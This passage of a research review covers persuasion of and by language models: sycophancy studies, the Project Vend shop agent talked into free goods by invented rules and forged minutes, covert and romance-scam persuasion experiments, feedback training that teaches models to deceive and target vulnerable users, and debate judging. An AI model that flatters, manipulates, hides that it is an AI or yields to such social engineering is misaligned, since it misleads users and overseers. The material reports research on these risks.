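Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if the prompt cites a survey in which people favoured it, but that citing a survey of AIs has no effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) likewise found that models deferred more to human experts than to other language models, on questions of fact and of ethics. Both findings fit the first part of the account above well, because human writing contains many examples of people following other people's advice and, until recently, contained almost none of people following a chatbot's.

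A more direct test is to look at models before and after each stage of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, did this with 13 versions of models from five families. They gave each model multiple-choice questions and added a claim that some wrong answer was right. Let $p(a)$ be the probability the model gives to its own answer and $p(x)$ the probability it gives to the answer in the claim. The model's lead is

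$$\text{gap} = \log p(a) - \log p(x),$$

and the amount by which a claim reduces the gap is its push. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap was at the start. Suppose that a model gives its own answer 90% and the other answer 5%, a gap of about 2.9. A push of 3 is enough to change its answer. If it had started at 99% and 0.5%, the gap would have been about 5.3, and the same push would have left the answer unchanged.

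A model can look resistant to pressure when it is just very confident in its answers. Yao and colleagues found that the later stages of training made models about two to twenty times as confident. The models then changed fewer answers when a question came with a claim, even though the claims still pushed them about as hard as before, or harder.

Models already deferred to credible sources after pre-training. Every base model moved further towards an answer when a professor endorsed it than when an unreliable stranger did. Across ten such comparisons, four sets of questions and five pairs of models, the difference had the same direction in the base model and its post-trained version in 196 of 200 cases. But mentioning an answer without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement, so some of the apparent deference is just a tendency to repeat what is in the prompt.

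The tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin. When a user replied that an answer seemed wrong, without offering a reason or an alternative, the base models mostly kept their answers. The trained models gave them up more often, and the finished versions generally abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. This supports the idea that later training adds to the tendency, but human ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the behaviour appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers before any preference training. In one family of models, preference training then reduced it.

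These were small models answering quiz questions, and changing an answer is different from dropping a refusal. The results make the explanation by Meincke and colleagues more plausible, but they don't establish that the same process leads models to comply with dangerous requests.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

Laboratory prompts are short, and the model loses nothing by complying. Project Vend put a model in a job where customers had a reason to bargain. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over the workplace chat.

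Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and other customers then used those discounts to get their own prices reduced. It gave some things away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Someone asked why it offered an employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees. It agreed that this was a problem and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

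The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse dangerous requests but had not trained it to run a shop, which involves saying no to pleasant customers. The company suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made the agent far too willing to grant people's requests.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and better tools, and added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the first. Business improved a great deal, and discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many of the same blind spots.

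Changing the procedure helped much more. The company told the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its offers less generous and more realistic. The staff still found ways round it. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. The agent accepted this, confused choosing the chief executive's name with electing a chief executive, and announced that a member of staff now ran the business. The project's overseers had to reverse the decision.

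Journalists were even more successful. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account republished by To Vima, Anthropic installed the shop in the *Journal*'s office, and nearly 70 reporters got access to the chat. One of them cited a company rule that did not exist, and the agent cut every price to zero. After Anthropic brought in the newer model and the chief executive agent, another reporter produced forged board minutes suspending all for-profit sales. Both agents eventually accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

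Project Vend had no control group, and the customers were trying hard to cause trouble. Anthropic had added no special filters against manipulation, and Logan Graham, who leads the team that ran the tests, said the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic's customers use. The failures are therefore weak evidence of how often a normal product would go wrong. But the project does show that strangers can talk a model out of its instructions about money even while it follows its rules about dangerous substances.

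A later case involves a person who was entitled to direct the model. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), citing *Time*, describes another shop, where Andon Labs had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, manage human staff. When one employee had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, the model first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after someone from Andon Labs asked it to consider whether this person was "really the right fit", which the company's chief executive admitted was a leading question. Dismissal may well have been reasonable, but it would be misleading to call it simply the AI's decision.

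### Is the weakness "sociological, not technical"?

Meincke and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability they found is "sociological, not technical". Much research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, concerns odd strings of characters or flaws specific to one model, but persuasion requires neither. The reporters who emptied the shop used their professional skills, and people with no technical training can flatter, plead or lie about who they are.

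The effect also held across models from three companies, each with its own approach to safety training. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in five openly released models. Each model received two harmless but contradictory instructions, one of them preceded by a short social cue, such as a claim of urgency. The cues shifted which instruction the models followed, and the most effective kinds of cue were much the same across all five. The paper adds that this susceptibility is not necessarily a flaw. Urgency and expertise are sometimes good reasons to act differently, and a model that ignored them would be less useful.

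All of this concerns who can exploit the weakness. Its cause, according to the paper itself, is training, a technical process that developers control. If the weakness were not technical at all, changing how developers build and train models should make little difference to it.

Reasoning seems to make models less susceptible to some kinds of influence. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning cut the effect of emotional appeals, user preferences and role-play by 65% on average in decisions about whom to treat first in an emergency, but by only 5% to 26% on a test of social bias. It also made the models *more* sensitive to worked examples in the prompt, perhaps because they treated the examples as evidence of what the task required. That sensitivity might help explain why commitment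 was so effective in the PNAS study, since a request the model has already granted resembles a worked example.

Meincke and Shapiro also found that reasoning helped models resist persuasion. The models' reasoning sometimes identified the user's messages as flattery, and Dolan reports that compliance fell sharply when a model detected a persuasion tactic. Persuaders can respond with subtler tactics, as they do with people.

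Developers can also train models directly to resist persuasion. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes training models on cases in which they had wrongly changed their minds. GPT-4o mini, the model from the 2025 pilot, then resisted 98.6% of the time, and Mistral-7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%, but Llama models stayed below 14%. The experiment tested stated beliefs, not responses to harmful requests, and a high score is desirable only if the model still accepts good reasons. Even so, near-complete resistance in one model suggests that the weakness is at least partly technical.

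The PNAS study used small, cheap versions of each company's models, which may have exaggerated the problem. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 open models of different sizes on factual questions. An expert's endorsement of a wrong answer changed the model's answer 55% of the time. Among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones gave way less often. This training usually made models above seven billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) more robust, but it made some smaller ones less so. It helped mainly by strengthening models' initial preference for the right answer over the wrong one, rather than by reducing how far pressure shifted that preference.

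Capable models also hold out better when outnumbered. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which tested moral judgments, they mostly kept their positions when two out of three voices disagreed and gave way only when all three did. Weaker models yielded steadily more as the opposition grew.

But capability alone is no guarantee. Opus 5 showed the largest gain in Jordan's experiment, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed in the opposite direction, though it was about as likely to grant the small requests when they came alone. Companies also differ in what they train their models to refuse. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked models, without pressure or tricks, to argue for extreme positions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

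The 16-point rise also reflects the choice of borderline requests, and it would be wrong to expect the same rise for requests that models almost always refuse. The researchers picked substances from the middle band, where persuasion had a lot of room to change the result. The odds of compliance rose from $0.353/0.647 \approx 0.55$ to $0.513/0.487 \approx 1.05$, a factor of about 1.93. If persuasion had the same effect on the odds for a request that a model grants 1% of the time, compliance would rise to about 1.9%, an increase of less than one point. Nobody has shown that the factor would stay the same, and for a sufficiently dangerous request even a rise from 1% to 1.9% would be serious.

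Finally, the experiment measured what models wrote, not what would get past a company's separate filters. Suppose a filter checks only the replies and catches 95% of the harmful ones. The shares that reached the user would then be about 1.8% without persuasion and 2.6% with it. Persuasion would still increase the risk by almost half, but from a much lower level. Jordan recorded blocks by the providers' filters separately from refusals because, in his words, "no conversational turn can move" them. Filters also make mistakes, but flattering the model doesn't affect a filter that checks only its replies.

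The attack is social, but it is also a technical problem, because training, reasoning and filters all change how well it works. They may never stop it entirely, and Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever disappeared, so it is worth limiting what a persuaded model can do. In Project Vend, Anthropic never gave the AI shopkeeper access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before buying anything, however persuasive a customer was.

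## How models change people, and how people's approval changes models

Requiring an AI shopkeeper to get a person's approval before it buys anything helps only if that person judges the request well. The person relies mostly on the model's own account, and by 2026 models were better than expert humans at changing people's minds in writing. Developers also train models on people's ratings of model answers, so if people prefer flattering answers, later models may flatter them more.

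### Open persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The table gives each group's effect beyond that of the control chat.

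| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

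Limiting the AI's message length and speed worked much better. The models normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. A model held to roughly human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters, and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, so the AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply.

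The participants were bad at telling whether the information they received was true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as true ones. Someone who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check many of them, so persuasion that supplies information can seem fair to the listener even when it is deceptive.

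True claims may not be much more persuasive than false ones, even when the subject is a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. When the prompt allowed lying, models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative. The truth still had some advantages, since arguing against a theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for it.

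People can change their answers in a survey without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. It's hard to know whether this ratio would hold for larger sums.

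Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Even so, these effects are large by the standards of politics. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But the experiments paid people to take part, and outside a study it's much harder to get someone to argue with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour than to show them an advertisement they didn't ask for.

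### Hidden persuasion

A chatbot that millions of people already use for recipes and homework could slant its answers whenever politics came up, without inviting anyone to a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that did this and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used the slanted chatbot, which argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

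Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can't quietly change what its users think about a political issue. That's probably because a covert persuader has to wait for the subject to come up and can't argue for long without being noticed, while an open persuader can use the whole conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

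How much they overstate it depends on how many people would willingly have such a conversation. If a fraction $f$ of users did, the average shift over all users would be $21f$ points, which exceeds the covert chatbot's one point when $f$ is above about 5%. Below that, covert argument would shift opinion more in total. In an electorate of 50 million people who all used the same slanted chatbot, one point would be 500,000 people. Reaching that number would require a company to slant its main product for months without anyone finding out, and the effect would have to last until the vote.

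The experiment also concerned a subject on which people already had a view. Hidden influence can be far stronger when people want help with a decision they haven't made yet. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent to help with several decisions. For each decision, the agent secretly favored one of two defensible options, chosen at random. The analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is a serious concern for people who oversee AI, and the one-point result shouldn't be generalized to every kind of covert influence.

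Evidence from real politics is thinner, but so far it fits the weak effect on settled opinions. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that technology this persuasive, available to every campaign and intelligence agency, should have had visible effects by now, and that there is no evidence of any. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, sponsors spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 vote. Most of the sponsors were Republicans, and the Democrats won easily. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Neither case involved long conversations with chatbots, and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Still, the two cases suggest that reaching people is a bigger obstacle than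 persuading them.

### A simulated romance scam

Reach is less of a problem for fraudsters, because they need only a few victims and can spend weeks on each. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text message and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust, which consists almost entirely of scripted text conversations.

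To see whether a model could do that work, the researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent instructed to hide that it was an AI. The researchers made the agent add small typos, delay its replies and go offline at night. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

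Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) did what the AI asked and four (18%) did what the human asked, a difference of only six volunteers. The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with a different excuse, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app.

Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, reported the result as a defeat for human scammers, but the human partners were university staff with six hours of training who took part as one of their work duties. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and often desperate reasons to succeed. The volunteers' trust scores, which were significantly higher for the AI overall, are somewhat better evidence. The volunteers also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a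 very good listener".

The experiment makes it plausible that a model can do the trust-building part of a scam about as well as a moderately trained person, and perhaps better. It provides little evidence about whether the model could persuade someone to hand over their savings. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, managers still gave that stage to their most experienced staff, and insiders said that trafficked labour was cheaper than using a model to run the conversations.

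Existing safeguards didn't help much. Three popular content filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations, and a single instruction not to reveal that they were AIs overrode the models' training to disclose it. As with the phishing emails, the text looked harmless, because most of the messages were ordinary questions such as how someone's day went.

### Distortion in ordinary use

A chatbot's advice may influence people in ways they would object to even when, as in most conversations, no one is using the chatbot for propaganda or theft. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations based on questions posted on Reddit and looked for persuasive techniques in the models' answers. At least one technique appeared in 7,654 of 7,657 answers, compared with 63.4% of the human replies to the same posts.

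The most common technique by far was an appeal to logic, which is usually what a person asking for advice wants. Models also tend to write long answers, which are more likely to contain at least one technique. The users in these conversations were simulated, so the comparison doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had a model rate each relevant conversation for three kinds of distortion. Suppose someone asks Claude about a partner who has stopped answering messages. If Claude confirms that the partner is secretly plotting against the user, it may distort the user's beliefs about reality. If it declares the partner "toxic" and the user adopts that verdict without considering what they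 themselves value, it may distort their value judgments. If it writes a break-up message that the user sends word for word, the user's action may not reflect what they really want.

The study mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what someone believed beforehand or did next. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

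Small rates like these produce large numbers when enough people use a product. If the rate were 0.5 per 1,000 and a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the expected number would be

$$0.0005 \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 50{,}000 \text{ conversations a day.}$$

Sharma and colleagues do the same calculation with their measured rate for distorted beliefs and get about 76,000.

But small error rates also produce large numbers. If the rating model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 5,000 as severe, that alone would add 20,000 false cases a day. When the researchers checked its ratings against human ones, more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. This is decent agreement, but the model could still rate a moderate case as severe. The first screening step also erred in the other direction, missing about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The figures are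 best taken as an order of magnitude, and Sharma and colleagues themselves warn against treating them as precise.

Evidence of actual harm is scarcer. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with complaints such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and report it, and people who still hold a false belief don't know there is anything to report.

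The risk also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A safety test that sampled requests in proportion to their frequency would therefore consist largely of conversations where this problem is rare.

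When Claude distorted people's beliefs, it was most often through sycophancy and seldom by inventing things. Users described a suspicion and asked whether they were right, Claude agreed emphatically, and they returned with a bigger suspicion. In most of these cases the user was actively looking for agreement, so some of the responsibility may lie with them. But Claude seems partly responsible too, as a friend would be if they answered "CONFIRMED" to every claim about secret surveillance.

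### How approval becomes training

A user who wants agreement will probably approve of it, and this approval can affect the next model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a business plan that loses money on every sale. One reply points this out, while another calls the plan brilliant. If users more often give the flattering reply a thumbs-up, the developer's ratings data will favor flattery. The developer then uses this data to train a preference model, a separate program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer, and uses its scores as the reward when training the next chatbot. That chatbot flatters more, its users approve, and their ratings go into the next round of training.

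The standard preference model gives each reply a score $r$ and predicts that people will prefer reply $A$ to reply $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If people choose the flattering reply 60% of the time, its score must be higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Developers usually train the chatbot by rewarding high scores and penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

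With $\beta = 1$, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5. A chatbot that flattered 10% of the time would then do so about 14% of the time after one round, and 46% after five rounds if each started from the previous result. With a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the share would reach about 87% in a single round. A fairly slight preference among users can therefore make a model flatter them much more often. Real training is more complicated, and developers often start again from a fresh base model, so that flattery carries over mainly through the data. But whether training makes flattery more or less common still depends only on whether flattery gets the higher score.

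Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that users do give it a higher score. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who rate conversations are not typical, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply. Still, if people generally disliked these conversations, the ratings should have been lower.

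The ratings also depended on whether the user had noticed a problem. Approval was above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the advice and regretted it. So a thumbs-up is a reasonable measure of what someone thinks of a reply at the time, but a poor guide to their opinion after acting on it.

Training on such ratings can produce much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the rest.

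Training would favour this kind of targeting because it can raise the average rating when manipulating everyone would lower it. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.5 but lowers anyone else's by 0.1. Manipulating everyone would change the average rating by $0.02 \times 0.5 - 0.98 \times 0.1 = -0.088$, so training would discourage it, but manipulating only the vulnerable users would change the average by $+0.01$, so training would encourage that. A safety tester would also have trouble catching the behaviour. If the tester read 100 random conversations, there would be a 13% chance that none involved a vulnerable user, and a tester who played only ordinary users would never see it.

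Competition can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Both experiments show that a model can learn manipulation from approval alone, without any developer wanting it. Their audiences were simulated, though, and real people might be harder to fool or quicker to complain.

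### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering and endorsed plainly bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

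OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic replies to under 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5%. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own count, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

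The protests show that users can influence which model a company offers even if it never trains on their ratings. A developer can remove thumbs-up ratings from its training data more easily than it can ignore cancelled subscriptions. The protests don't prove that people wanted flattery, since some users preferred GPT-4o's writing, had built their work around it, or resented losing it without notice.

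### Changing the training signal

But developers don't have to reward whatever users like. They can have experts judge the answers, or reward accuracy separately from approval, and many already train on examples generated from written principles as well as on human ratings. If frank replies score higher than flattering ones, training will reduce flattery through the same mathematics that amplified it.

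Some of the 2026 evidence supports this. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite distorting answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best. The share of distorting replies stayed about the same however many replies the model could choose from, so its average preference for distortion was close to zero. Raw user ratings would have suggested a positive preference. This breaks the loop because the problem needn't get worse with each round. But a neutral signal leaves existing sycophancy in place, and the preference model sometimes chose a distorting reply when a better one was available.

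A signal that penalised distortion could do more. Suppose that each reply independently has a 30% chance of being distorting, and that a perfect judge picks a non-distorting reply whenever there is one. With four replies to choose from, the judge would have to pick a distorting one only $0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%$ of the time. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because real replies to the same prompt resemble each other and no judge is perfect. As a less idealised example, Yao and colleagues found that preference training made one family of models give way under pressure less often.

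Costello and colleagues' experiments are also encouraging, although they concern instructions and refusals, not a new training signal. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A developer can therefore keep most of a model's persuasive ability and still greatly reduce its use for spreading falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that accuracy will have to come mostly from developers and deployers, because audiences are so poor at spotting false claims.

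The main difficulty with using a language model to filter out bad examples is that the filter can be fooled too. Williams and Carroll tried this kind of filtering, as well as adding safety training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, leading to subtler manipulation. A model trained to get good ratings will tend to learn whatever the filter misses. Penalising agreement too heavily also causes problems, because users are often right, and a model that disagrees with them needlessly is no more accurate than one that flatters them.

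Asking people later might work better than asking them immediately. The low ratings from users who regretted their messages suggest that people can recognise bad advice once they've seen what it led to. A developer could ask a sample of users a week or a month later whether they were glad they had followed the advice, and train on those answers. This would be slow, many people wouldn't respond, and it would miss the users who still believe something false. For those users, the developer would need to check the facts without relying on their opinions.

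## How human judges and reviewers fail or hold as safeguards

A developer who stops training on users' opinions still needs people to judge what a model has done, and technical safety schemes rely on them at several points. During training, raters compare a model's answers. When the answers are too hard to rate directly, a judge may hear arguments for and against them. Once the model works as an agent, a user approves or rejects its actions, and a reviewer reads the code it writes before anyone relies on it.

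When a safeguard depends on a person's judgment, that person's mistakes limit what it can achieve. Suppose an engineer proves that an agent can never delete a database without the user's approval. The proof still holds if the user approves every deletion without reading the request.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments matter at every stage of alignment training, but researchers have rarely examined how good those judgments are. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Co-author Geoffrey Irving had been making a similar case since 2019.

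### Why test alignment methods on people

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that any method which learns from people's answers depends on the psychology of the people answering, who may be biased, know too little about the subject, or lack the time to work through a hard question. Researchers can't find out how much this matters by improving machine learning, so Irving and Askell called for experiments with real people. They proposed that people play the AI systems too, because models in 2019 couldn't argue well enough to take part.

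Their main example was debate, a training method that Irving and two colleagues had proposed the year before. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning. The hope is that the most convincing thing to say will usually be true, because an opponent can expose a lie.

Two AI systems that argue against each other can help a human judge reach answers the judge couldn't have found alone. Suppose you ask them where to go on holiday, and one says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. You might never have thought of the passport, but you can easily check both claims once you hear them.

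Irving and Askell also tried a game in which two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. At the end, the judge could see only one pixel chosen by each player. In informal play, the honest player usually won by forcing the liar to commit to claims about smaller and smaller parts of the picture until a single pixel could settle the matter.

Debate could also make a bad judge worse. If a judge readily accepts evidence for what they already believe and resists evidence against it, debaters have a reason to supply more evidence that confirms those beliefs. Irving and Askell suggested that there may be a threshold of ability above which debate would improve people's judgment and below which it would mislead them further. They called this an intuition and noted that the threshold might differ from question to question.

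A judge who is right on average can still teach a model to lie about particular subjects. Suppose a judge sides with the honest debater 70% of the time on three quarters of all questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. A debater rewarded for winning would do best to be honest on the first group of questions and lie on the second, where lying would beat an honest opponent 70% of the time.

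### What happened when people judged debates

Irving joined the first team to take up the debate proposal, at OpenAI in late 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the team's work in *Writeup*. Its debates between people exposed flaws in the rules. According to AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science*, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making long arguments whose errors were hard to find. The team proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with ambiguity, but more recent human experiments haven't used it, so nobody knows how well it would work now.

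Later studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. They ran 448 sessions of each kind. Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

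The adviser did the most damage when it argued against judges who had started with the right answer, only 49% of whom kept it. Judges were still more likely to switch when the adviser was right, as 75% of those who had started with the wrong answer did.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single adviser, which was wrong about half the time by design. Combining the switching rates with the share of judges who started out right, judges would finish with the correct answer about 84% of the time after hearing a right adviser and 38% after hearing a wrong one. If the adviser is right a fraction $c$ of the time, and people react to it in the same way, their accuracy is roughly

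$$0.38 + 0.46c.$$

This exceeds debate's 70.1% once $c$ is above about 0.7. A good model is probably right more often than that on everyday factual questions, so a single adviser may be more useful than a debate. Debate is more attractive when nobody knows whether to trust the adviser, as is usual when the judge lacks the model's knowledge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the risks of "mirror life", and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people with a single adviser.

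The 16-point gain may overstate how much debate helped, because the debate group started below 50%, so even answering at random afterwards would have raised its accuracy. With roughly 90 people in the group, its final score of 57.6% also isn't clearly better than guessing. Another group, who read a debate before discussing it with each other, provides somewhat better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% before the discussion began, although that gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Together with the COVID-19 results, this makes it likely that debate helps people a little but still leaves them wrong on a large share of hard questions.

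Those debaters had to argue consistently, but nobody had told them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side exploits them. They had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, needless jargon, fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's view. The devices moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong.

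Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a device. Of those who did, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others, so noticing the tactic seems to help. But the researchers kept only devices that had already changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so typical rhetoric would probably have less effect.

Suppose an honest debater would normally win 55% of the time. If only the liar used such devices, a shift of 8.6 points would reduce this to about 46%, and training would begin to reward lying. If both sides learned to use them, the effects might roughly cancel, and training would then produce wordier but not necessarily less honest debaters. Liu and colleagues changed only one side of each debate, so their results don't show whether the effects would cancel.

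Judges in the study were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order looks like a bigger problem than rhetoric, but the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the honest side went first may have been easier.

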